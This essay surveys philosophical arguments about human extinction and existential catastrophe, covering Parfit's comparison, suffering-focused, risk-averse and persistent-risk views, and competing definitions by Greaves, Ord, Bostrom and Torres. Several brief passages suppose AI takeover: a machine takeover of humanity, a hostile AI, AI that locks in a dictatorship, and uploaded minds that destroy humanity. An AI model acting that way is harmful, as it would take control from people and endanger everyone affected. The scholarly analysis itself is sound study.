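James Fanciullo raises another problem in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024). If humanity has value of its own, preserving it will sometimes conflict with the well-being of future people, and he argues that views which give it such value cannot plausibly resolve the conflict. If the only possible future were a wretched one, for example, Frick's supporters would have to say how much misery humanity's survival was worth. Fanciullo prefers to explain the reasons against extinction by the well-being of future lives alone, which brings him closer to the total view.

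### Views that give priority to suffering

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain and that we should aim for the least avoidable suffering. Taken literally, this is negative utilitarianism, on which happiness has no positive value. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that the view would favour using a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly, since they would all have suffered at least a little had they lived. Mogensen points out that human extinction might leave other animals to suffer, so Smart's conclusion follows only if the weapon kills every creature that can suffer, or if human extinction reduces suffering overall.

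Few philosophers now accept negative utilitarianism, but David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. The pleasures in a life therefore give it no advantage over never existing, while the pains are a disadvantage. Since every life contains some pain, he argues, every life is a net harm to the person who lives it. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more people.

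Mogensen grants Benatar's two premises but argues that his conclusion does not follow from them. A life might have two parts, each with mild pleasure worth 1 and no pain. Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. Another life might have great pleasure worth 5 in the first part and slight suffering worth −1 in the second. Most people would think this second life better than the first, since the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. If they are right, the second life cannot be worse than never existing, but Benatar says it is. He could avoid this contradiction only by denying that it is ever better for someone to accept some pain for the sake of greater happiness.

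On less extreme views, the answer depends on how good the lives of the survivors and their descendants would be. The total view also implies that extinction is less bad than near-extinction if the survivors face a future with more suffering than happiness. If *F* stands for the net value of future lives, measured in ordinary good lives, instead of their number, the loss from the second step is 0.08 billion + *pF*. At *p* = 0.9, this becomes negative once *F* falls below about −89 million, so it would be better for the last 80 million people to die too. That is very little net misery for a future of 10¹⁶ lives, so anyone who holds the total view and expects the future to be even slightly bad on balance will disagree with Parfit about whether the second step makes things worse, as well as about how much it matters.

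On some views, a life can be worth living and still not improve the world. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's well-being before adding up the total. If the critical level is 10 and the survivors' descendants are subsistence farmers with lives worth 6, each of them lowers the total by 4. A permanent farming society, which is a partial recovery on the total view, could then be worse than extinction even if its members were glad to be alive.

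The total view has the opposite difficulty with some bad futures. According to a Queen's University summary, the philosopher Owen Clifton notes that a dystopia could contain more happiness than a utopia if it had many more people. So someone who thinks it would be terrible to lose a utopian future, but not a dystopian one, cannot base this view on total happiness.

### Counting the animals

The philosopher Todd May argues that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable because of what people do to animals. The United States alone produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, more than the number of people now alive. Some writers think these chickens have the worst lives of any farm animal. Others deny that the farms cause suffering on a large scale, arguing that the chickens have ample food and water and that only about 5 per cent die before slaughter.

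A war that killed 99 per cent of people would presumably end most factory farming at once. Killing the last 1 per cent would guarantee that it never came back. On May's reasoning, a high chance of recovery therefore makes extinction look better, the reverse of its effect in Parfit's argument. May has to assume that the survivors' descendants would treat animals as we do, and they might not.

The effect on wild animals is even harder to judge. Populations of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28 per cent over about forty years, and human activity caused much of the decline. The decline counts against human survival if the missing animals would have had good lives, but it might count in favour if most wild animals have lives full of hunger, disease and early death, as some researchers believe. Mogensen also describes a version of the total view on which some human goods, such as understanding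 or artistic creation, outrank any amount of lesser pleasure and pain, so even billions of slightly bad animal lives could not outweigh the best human ones.

### If morality should be cautious about risk

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, keeps the total view but changes how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. His example is a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, for an average of 50. Under expected utility theory, she should maximise the average and take the gamble, but it seems perfectly rational for her to take the 49.

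Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows this. The theory starts with the value of an option's worst possible outcome, then adds each possible improvement over it. It multiplies each improvement by *R*(*x*), a function of the probability *x* of doing at least that well, rather than by *x* itself. For a cautious person, *R*(*x*) is smaller than *x*. Pettigrew uses *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which turns an even chance into about 0.35 and makes the gamble on 100 species worth about 35 certain ones.

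He then considers four possible futures and two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. A value of 1 is one extremely happy year of human life, and the long futures last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time. The last two columns show how a donation changes each probability, in units of one in ten billion.

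| Future | Value | Probability today | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The crucial assumption is the +1 in the bottom row, which reflects the risk that efforts to secure a long and happy future might make it long without making it happy. Under expected utility theory, the Happy Future Fund is still the best choice, because it raises the chance of the best future three times as much as the chance of the worst. A donation to it is worth about 2 billion happy years on average, while a donation to the Quiet End Foundation loses about 2,000.

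Buchak's theory reverses the order. The function *x*^1.5 is almost flat near zero, so a small increase in a one-in-a-million chance of the best future counts for only about 0.0015 times its actual size. A small increase in the chance of the worst future counts for 1.5 times its actual size, a thousand times as much. The Happy Future Fund's three-to-one advantage is far too small to offset this difference. A donation to the fund now loses the equivalent of about 1.5 billion happy years, while a donation to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 3 billion.

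Pettigrew extends this to people who are not cautious themselves. He imagines a climber who leads seven others roped to her and must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so everyone may have a duty to choose cautiously on their behalf.

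Critics can resist the argument at several points, including its use of Buchak's theory. Suppose the birdwatcher must choose again the next day between another certain 49 species and a gamble that lets her see 100 exactly when the first gamble fails. If she takes the certain option both times, she sees 98 species, though taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, Buchak's theory will lead her to take both gambles, and if she doesn't know, she has done nothing irrational.

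Someone could also dispute the values by arguing that a happy future might contain art and science that are good in themselves, beyond the pleasure they give, while a miserable future contains nothing correspondingly bad. Pettigrew allows that this would favour the Happy Future Fund if the added value were large enough, but he finds the move rather ad hoc. He says he has not found a clear mistake in the argument, though he hopes there is one.

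The probabilities seem a weaker point. In the table, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chances of the best and worst futures by equal amounts, even though the worst starts out a thousand times less likely, so the donation removes a fifth of the chance of the worst future but only one five-thousandth of the chance of the best. A cause of extinction would not normally reduce the chance of miserable futures so disproportionately. If it reduced the chance of every surviving future in the same proportion, the changes in the best and worst futures would almost cancel out, and the lower chance of the mediocre future would make the Quiet End Foundation the wrong choice even for Pettigrew's cautious donor.

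For the same reason, Pettigrew's figures do not overturn Parfit's view of extinction. Parfit compared a world with survivors to a world without any, a much larger difference than a donation makes. Pettigrew calculates that the world with its present chances has a risk-weighted value of about 10¹³, while certain extinction within a century is worth 10⁶. Survival is therefore ten million times better even with the cautious formula. Extinction would be better only if the chance of the long and miserable future were above about 1 in 1.5 million, two thirds of the chance he gives to the long and happy one. Without risk aversion, the threshold would be about 1 in 500,000. These thresholds differ by a factor of three, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely, so how likely a miserable future is matters more here than how cautious we should be.

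Buchak herself draws a more moderate conclusion, according to Pettigrew. In a 2019 lecture she argued that, under her theory, a fixed sum is better spent on preventing extinction than on improving the health of people alive today, but better spent on present health than on trying to make a good long-term future even better.

### If the risk stays high

Large estimates of the future assume that humanity will last long enough to have one. David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* examines what happens if it probably won't. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *h*, of going extinct in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *h*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *h*)², and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries gives an expected value for the future of

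*v*(1 − *h*)/*h*.

If *h* is 20 per cent, the future is worth four centuries. Some well-known estimates of the risk this century are close to 20 per cent. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six.

Now suppose we cut the risk in this century by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Our chance of survival rises by *fh*. Surviving gives us this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v*/*h*, so the expected gain is *fh* × *v*/*h* = *fv*. This gain does not depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and eliminating it for a century is worth only one century. This is because a higher risk means there is more to prevent, but also that whatever we save will probably be lost sooner.

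The model covers only extinction, but we can use its estimate of the future in Parfit's comparison. If 10 billion people are born each century, four centuries make *F* = 40 billion. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war have a 90 per cent chance of recovering that future, the war loses about 12 billion lives in expectation, and killing the survivors too loses about 36 billion more. Parfit's ranking still holds, but the last 1 per cent of deaths are only three times as bad as the first 99 per cent, compared with nine times when the future was vast.

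| Extinction risk per century | Expected future | First 99% of deaths cost | Last 1% of deaths cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 century | 8.9 billion lives | 9.1 billion lives | 1.0 |
| 20% | 4 centuries | 11.9 billion | 36.1 billion | 3.0 |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 56.9 billion | 441 billion | 7.7 |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 1,007 billion | 8,991 billion | 8.9 |

A lower chance of recovery can remove even the factor of three. If *h* is 20 per cent and the survivors have a 60 per cent chance of recovery, the loss is about 24 billion lives at each of the two steps.

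Thorstad tests whether more optimistic assumptions about growth would raise the value of reducing risk. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the future is worth 20 times as much as the present century at *h* = 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century, instead of a tenth as much. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries. The gains are much larger when risk is low. At 0.2 per cent, the cut is worth 50 present centuries with linear growth and almost 50,000 with quadratic growth.

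The main reply is that the risk may be high now but fall later, once humanity has learned to manage its most dangerous technologies. Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent a century after that, the future is worth about 640 centuries, and Parfit's ratio returns to almost nine. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, and the future is again worth about four centuries.

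Thorstad compares two patients who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. For the first, the danger lasts a weekend and a long life may follow, so it makes sense to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. For the second, the danger lasts a year, so the patient will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and should try to enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Even if all countries acted as one, he argues, they would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a single country with 5 per cent of the world's people. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument, modelling how richer societies might choose to spend more on safety, so that risk first rises and then falls.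 *High risk, low reward* objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas most people who expect high risks worry about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they rarely do.

Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad thinks a few settlements in the solar system would offer little protection against an engineered pandemic or a hostile artificial intelligence. He does not address the argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because he considers that question too large for one paper.

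These doubts leave open whether the dangerous period will be short or the risk will stay high permanently. Even a small chance of lasting safety can greatly raise the expected value of the future. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance to a constant risk of 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to a constant risk of 0.1 per cent, should value the future at about 100 centuries. The value stays near four centuries only for someone who is very confident that humanity will never become much safer. In a blog post on the paper, Thorstad argues more narrowly that people who want to show that preventing extinction is hugely important may undermine their own case by insisting that the risk is very high.

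### If other minds would take our place

Extinction is also less bad if someone else would go on to have a future like ours. Let *q* be the share of humanity's lost future that another intelligent species, or beings we had created, could be expected to achieve after we were gone. The loss from the second step is then 0.08 billion + (*p* − *q*)*F*. With a very large future and a 90 per cent chance of recovery, a *q* of 10 per cent reduces Parfit's ratio from nine to eight, a *q* of 50 per cent reduces it to four, and a *q* of 80 per cent makes the two steps about equal. If *q* were higher than *p*, extinction would lose less of the future than a war with survivors, provided that struggling survivors would prevent any replacement from appearing.

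Bostrom gives reasons not to rely on another intelligent species evolving, which suggest that *q* is low. But *q* may depend on the cause of extinction. Mogensen notes that a pathogen engineered to kill people is less likely to spread to distantly related animals. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone, by contrast, would destroy much else as well. Neither case gives much reason to think that the surviving animals would one day build a civilisation.

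Beings we create are harder to classify. Mogensen imagines a future in which no biological humans remain, but billions of minds copied from human brains live on in computers, with personalities and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would not call this extinction, and it fits the definition only if those minds do not count as our descendants. The simplest definition is that humanity ends with the last *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* (2024) that this misses part of what philosophers mean when they talk about the value of humanity.

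Which successors would be good enough depends on why extinction is bad. On the total view, they only need to have happy lives, so a world of contented strangers could replace us completely. Someone who shares Frick's concern for humanity itself will care how closely the successors resemble us. Others care more about the successors' values, and would accept very strange descendants if they had become strange for good reasons. On a person-affecting view, successors do nothing for the people who die, unless those people had hoped someone would continue their work.

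### Which views keep the difference?

Parfit's claim can fail in two ways. The last 1 per cent of deaths may be bad but less bad than the first 99 per cent, or they may make the outcome better. The table lists these cases separately, with an assumed 90 per cent chance of recovery wherever that matters.

| View or assumption | Effect on Parfit's claim |
|---|---|
| Total view, with a long and good future | Keeps it: the last 1% of deaths are about nine times as bad as the first 99% |
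| Total view, with a constant 20% risk per century | Shrinks the difference to about three times |
| Total view, with a replacement for half of the lost future | Shrinks the difference to about four times |
| Humanity has value in itself | Keeps a special loss in the last 1%, but does not settle whether it exceeds 7.92 billion deaths |
| Person-affecting view, counting only deaths | Reverses the ranking: the first 99% are 99 times as bad |
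| Person-affecting view, with a need for successors | Still reverses the ranking unless having no successors is almost as bad as dying |
| Total view with risk aversion | Keeps it on Pettigrew's figures; extinction becomes the better outcome if a long and miserable future is only slightly less likely than a long and happy one |
| Priority to suffering, or a future that is bad on balance | Can make extinction better than near-extinction |

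## Can a catastrophe be existential if people survive it?

On the total view, a war that some people survive can be almost as bad as extinction if the survivors' descendants never recover. Most writers on existential risk therefore count some catastrophes with survivors as existential. Greaves shows that the simpler definition, which counts only human extinction, includes some harmless events and omits some terrible ones.

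Defining existential catastrophe as human extinction includes harmless events. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, and an end that came as late as physics allowed would hardly be a catastrophe. Bostrom pointed out that human extinction also need not be a catastrophe if our descendants become a different species. Greaves thinks the same could be true of a takeover by machines that feel nothing, if they go on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Our successors need not live on Earth either, since humanity could continue on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable. Greaves's best definition based on extinction alone is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

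Counting only extinction as an existential catastrophe omits some terrible events. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took power, since after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. But if only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe was the eruption.

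Greaves also considers extreme climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner. If the planet could feed only 2 billion people from now on instead of 8 billion, three quarters of future lives would never happen.

### How survivors could lose their future

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, sorts them by what kind of world remains. Extinction leaves no people, and unrecoverable collapse leaves people but no civilisation. What Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia leaves civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value". The two lists overlap roughly as follows.

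| Bostrom's class | What happens | Closest of Ord's types |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches maturity | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecoverable collapse, or dystopia if civilisation stays intact |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right | Unrecoverable dystopia |
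| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good | Any of the three |

Permanent stagnation includes collapse without recovery, the plateauing described earlier, and a cycle in which civilisation keeps rebuilding and collapsing. Flawed realisation covers civilisations that have highly advanced technology but almost nothing of value, such as one run by machines without consciousness. It also covers civilisations that start well but cannot last.

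Ord gave two examples of existential catastrophes that people survive in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever. In the other, "a world in chains", a totalitarian regime enslaves everyone. Both would be horrible to live in, but an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be horrible for the people living through it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a commentary on Bostrom and Ord by the research group Convergence Analysis, describes cases that people might welcome. The whole world might irreversibly commit to a single fundamentalist religion, or give up further technological progress for good. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but may have lost most of what life could have offered.

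An existential catastrophe can also unfold slowly. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change over the next hundred years is the chance of passing a point of no return within that time, even if the worst effects arrive much later.

### Actual value, expected value or potential?

Grouping extinction, collapse and dystopia together makes sense only if they share a feature that other disasters lack. Greaves compares three candidates for this feature: the loss of actual value, of expected value, or of potential.

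On the first account, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Nobody could be certain at the time whether an event met this definition. A global dictatorship that seemed certain to last would not be an existential catastrophe if it happened to fall after ten years.

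Trivial acts can also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes whom the stranger meets and when, and so which people are born later. If one of those people founds a permanent world dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", because it has no bad practical consequences. Nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to one. Counting only the harm contained in the event itself, as the deaths are part of a tsunami, would exclude such acts, but it might also exclude extinction, since most of what makes extinction so bad is the absence of everything that would have come later.

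Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the second account, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value. Their example is a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. We have the same reasons to prevent such a regime as to prevent one with no escape, but it is unclear whether it is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording, because if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. On the expected-value account, the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe because it makes a good future very unlikely. If the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, because it removes most of the remaining expected value. Both events count as existential catastrophes, but if the chance of escape was 1 per cent, the first destroys 99 times as much expected value as the second.

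Bostrom and Ord use the third account, the loss of potential. Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves argues that if potential means the best future that is still possible, it hardly ever falls. In the regime with a 1 per cent chance of escape, a wonderful future is still possible, so on this definition no potential has been lost. Even after extinction, there is an extremely small physical chance that a random fluctuation of matter would recreate everyone.

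"Potential" could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This reading leaves out the cases that worry people most, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a danger because humanity might not act well. Greaves concludes that "potential" is a useful term only if it means expected value, and that saying "expected value" would be less confusing.

### How much of the future has to go?

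Greaves writes α for the fraction of expected value that an event must destroy to count as existential. If *V* is the expected value of everything to come, *V*(event) is its value given the event, and *V*(extinction) is its value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, the event is an existential catastrophe when

*V* − *V*(event) > α × [*V* − *V*(extinction)].

She suggests 90 per cent for α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She doesn't try to settle the choice, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Ord, as Convergence Analysis quotes him, also leaves the threshold vague, but he requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The phrase "very little remains" suggests a threshold closer to 90 per cent than to 50.

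The difference is large when people survive. In Parfit's 99 per cent war, where *p* is the chance of recovery, the expected loss is 7.92 billion + (1 − *p*)*F* lives out of 8 billion + *F*. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the deaths in the war barely affect the fraction lost, which is almost exactly 1 − *p*. The war is therefore existential if *p* is below 0.5 when α = 0.5, but only if *p* is below 0.1 when α = 0.9.

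The death toll therefore doesn't settle whether a catastrophe is existential. The chances of recovery in the following table are invented.

| Catastrophe | Share who die | *p* | Expected value lost | Existential at α = 0.5? | Existential at α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that spares much of the world's farmland | 99% | 0.8 | 20% | Yes if α were below 0.2, so no | No |
| War that also ruins the climate for centuries | 99% | 0.3 | 70% | Yes | No |
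| War after which large-scale farming is impossible | 99% | 0.05 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover by a very stable world dictatorship | 1% | 0.05 | 95% | Yes | Yes |

The first three catastrophes kill the same number of people, but the answers are different for each. The dictatorship kills far fewer, yet its answers are the same as those for the worst of the wars.

At α = 0.5, the war is existential if it destroys more than half of everything at stake. Killing the survivors as well could then destroy only the remainder, which is less than half, so the first 99 per cent of deaths would be the greater loss. Parfit's ranking is therefore correct only for wars that are not existential catastrophes by this standard.

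The immediate deaths matter more if humanity's future is short. With a constant 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, *F* is about 40 billion lives, and the war is existential at α = 0.5 whenever *p* is below about 0.6. If *F* were less than 7.84 billion, the deaths alone would be more than half of the total, so the war would be existential even if recovery were certain.

Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, but Greaves would probably not want to call it an existential catastrophe because it ends, whereas the outcomes that worry researchers last for the rest of humanity's future. Her preferred definition therefore requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value.

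The choice of definition also affects estimates of risk, even among people who agree on every fact about a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of the 99 per cent war this century, and *p* is 0.4. If existential catastrophes are losses of actual value, the war contributes a risk of 6 per cent, because humanity would fail to recover in six cases out of ten. If they are losses of expected value, the war contributes the full 10 per cent at α = 0.5, because it is existential as soon as it happens. At α = 0.9 it contributes nothing by itself, though some later event might still destroy what remained of the survivors' prospects.

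### The secret lock-in

Expected value depends on what people know, which causes a further difficulty. In a case that Greaves calls Secret lock-in, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Greaves asks whether the public finding out would be a further existential catastrophe.

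Suppose that, before the discovery, people reasonably put the chance that the regime is permanent at 20 per cent, and that they would regain their whole future if it fell. The expected value of the future is then 0.8*F*. If the discovery raises the chance to 99 per cent, the expected value drops to 0.01*F*, a loss of almost 99 per cent. So if we measure the loss by how much the news lowers the expected value, the discovery is an existential catastrophe at either value of α. The takeover is not, because people thought it had only a 20 per cent chance of being permanent. On the actual-value definition, the takeover is the existential catastrophe and the discovery is not, because the future was already lost when people made the discovery.

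Greaves prefers to call the takeover the catastrophe. She gets this result while still using expected value by calculating what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal. In her method, called counterfactual imaging, we imagine that the discovery happens but leave everything before it unchanged. The discovery doesn't change whether the regime is permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 20 per cent, the expected value stays at 0.8*F*, and the discovery causes no loss. Some of the imagined discoveries are therefore false alarms, where people find convincing evidence that a regime is permanent but it later falls. Philosophers also separate causes from evidence in Newcomb's problem, where a choice can be good evidence that someone will receive a reward without helping to cause it.

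Whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe still depends on how we describe it. If we describe it as "a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow takes power", it destroys nearly all expected value, but if we describe it as "a dictatorship takes power", it destroys a fifth, on the evidence people had. Under the second description, nothing in the story is an existential catastrophe at either threshold, although humanity has lost its future.

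One could avoid this by using objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do, since the regime's real chance of falling doesn't depend on what the public believes. But it is hard to say what those chances are. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the chance of whatever actually happens is always 1, and no event ever changes it. Greaves considers the kind of chance people mean when they talk about politics, as when President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". These chances depend on how detailed a description of the world we use, and she finds no obviously correct level of detail. She leans towards probabilities based on evidence but admits that they are awkward too, because once everyone knows about a lock-in, learning that it happened changes nobody's expectations, so we have to judge it by the evidence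 available beforehand.

### Does the broad concept mix facts with values?

Unlike extinction, a loss of value is partly a matter of opinion. Torres (2015) argues in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that no facts could settle what humanity's potential is. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to become something greater than human, may measure it by economic growth and the power to process information. Anarcho-primitivists may think humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering, so they might regard Ord's world of permanent foragers as a success. Talking about expected value doesn't remove the disagreement, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about.

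Torres also describes an extinction that Bostrom's definition could miss. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it makes many copies of itself. The copies become vastly more intelligent, destroy humanity, then settle the universe and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by a transhumanist's standards, achieved its potential. To fix the definition, Torres suggests defining the victims as the people alive now or any future population that we care about, but we would still have to decide whom we care about.

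In a later essay that year, *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres criticised the grid that Bostrom and Ćirković used in their 2008 book. Its levels of scope are personal, local, global and trans-generational. The first three concern space and the last adds time, so a harmful mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants fits none of them. The grid also classes some catastrophes with survivors as "terminal", which most readers would take to mean that nobody survives. Torres proposed separate scales for space, time and intensity, with "terminal" used in its ordinary sense. A permanent world dictatorship would then be classed as global, trans-generational and endurable.

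Torres at first wanted to reserve "existential risk" for events that end our lineage, but decided that some survivable ones should count too. The gap between peace and the worst permanent dictatorship may be as great as the gap Parfit saw between 99 and 100 per cent of people dying. Humanity also cannot learn from either kind of disaster, because it gets no second try.

Two other critics, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk*, have proposed dividing the field into separate studies of extinction risks, catastrophic risks, and the ethics of each kind of outcome. Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction, which has a fairly precise biological meaning, without first agreeing on what makes a future good. This would make estimates easier to compare. Ord's one-in-six estimate, for example, also covers collapse and dystopia, so it is not the chance that everyone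 dies.

Defenders of the broad concept accept part of this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means, because everyone understands the term, and Convergence Analysis gives the same advice. Writers often ignore this advice. The review *Extinction of the human species*, for example, gives Bostrom's broad definition and then says that it may use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably.

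Separate terms seem clearly better for reporting probabilities, but people still need the broad concept when choosing what to prevent. Someone who could cut either the risk of extinction or the risk of a permanent world dictatorship has to compare the two outcomes, which requires a value judgement. Greaves points out that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad may need a term for other outcomes that would ruin the future. But they would need a standard of badness other than extinction.

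### Does the definition belittle past atrocities?

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the broad concept for being too narrow. On Bostrom's 2002 grid, a genocide is a local event. He wrote that even the worst wars and epidemics so far were, for humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he published a graph of world population whose caption notes that the world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on it. The chapter calls this callous and says it comes close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples on the ground that something of humanity survived.

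The chapter also argues that genocide meets Bostrom's own standard. People who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently, and doing so lastingly restricts what humanity can be. The chapter cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. Yet, according to the chapter, existential risk researchers pay almost no attention to the large literature on genocide. A search of the academic database JSTOR returned 43,926 results for "genocide" and a little over 100 for "existential risk".

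Defenders can reply that the definition sorts events by how much of humanity's future they destroy, not by how wicked they are or how much their victims suffer. Convergence Analysis similarly notes, about lesser losses of potential, that "non-existential" does not mean "not important". This is a good answer to the claim that the definition itself excuses genocide, but a less convincing one about priorities, because people use the concept to decide where money and attention should go. A definition cannot settle whether atrocities should come second, because that depends on how much weight future lives deserve.

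The complaint about neglected research is harder to dismiss. A regime that took over the world to remake humanity by force could cause an unrecoverable dystopia, one of Ord's three types of existential catastrophe, even if it killed only a small part of the population. Historians of genocide and totalitarianism know how regimes with similar aims have gained power and how people have resisted them, so their work is directly relevant to this risk.

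### Who could know that a loss is permanent?

*Endgame Philosophy* also objects that Bostrom defined existential events so strictly that one would be "verifiable only after everyone is already gone". This is true of extinction, but people would still be alive to observe a collapse or a dystopia. They would struggle to know whether it was permanent, since a thousand years without cities does not prove that nobody will ever build one again.

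Torres objects to the word "permanent" for the opposite reason, that it excludes too much. A collapse that left civilisation in ruins for a billion years before it recovered would use up almost all of Earth's remaining habitable time, but it would not be existential under Bostrom's definition because the damage would not be permanent.

Defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value largely answers both complaints. People can call a collapse existential if they have good reason to think recovery is unlikely, and a recovery that comes after nearly all the value is gone does little to reduce the loss. Ord's own definition also allows for uncertainty, since it includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery". But Greaves's requirement that the loss be permanent seems to bring back part of the problem. If a regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling does fall, a loss that was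 enormous in expectation turns out not to be permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that humanity might recover from an existential catastrophe. They call such a recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and define it as an event that greatly increases expected value. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a reader asked whether anything close to an existential catastrophe had already happened. Someone suggested the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano, and wrote that about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. A commenter then questioned whether the eruption had destroyed most expected value. If the survivors had only a 30 per cent chance of lasting, the eruption did destroy most expected value and was an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5. It was not one on the actual-value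 definition, because the survivors' descendants now number 8 billion.

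## How many people must survive for humanity to continue?

If the Toba eruption really left only about 1,000 breeding pairs, they were enough for humanity to continue, but we can't tell from one case how lucky they were. For rare animals, conservation biologists estimate the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a good chance of lasting for a stated period. The estimate depends on the chance and the period chosen, so a figure such as "500 people" means little unless both are specified.

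A population below the minimum may still survive. If the minimum is the size that gives a 99 per cent chance of survival, a slightly smaller population has a chance slightly under 99 per cent.

### Why small populations die out

In the smallest groups, the main danger is bad luck. If a group has only five children in a generation, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five are the same sex, in which case the group will die out with that generation unless outsiders join. With twenty children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. An accident that drowned six adults could also end a group of ten, though it would hardly change the prospects of a town.

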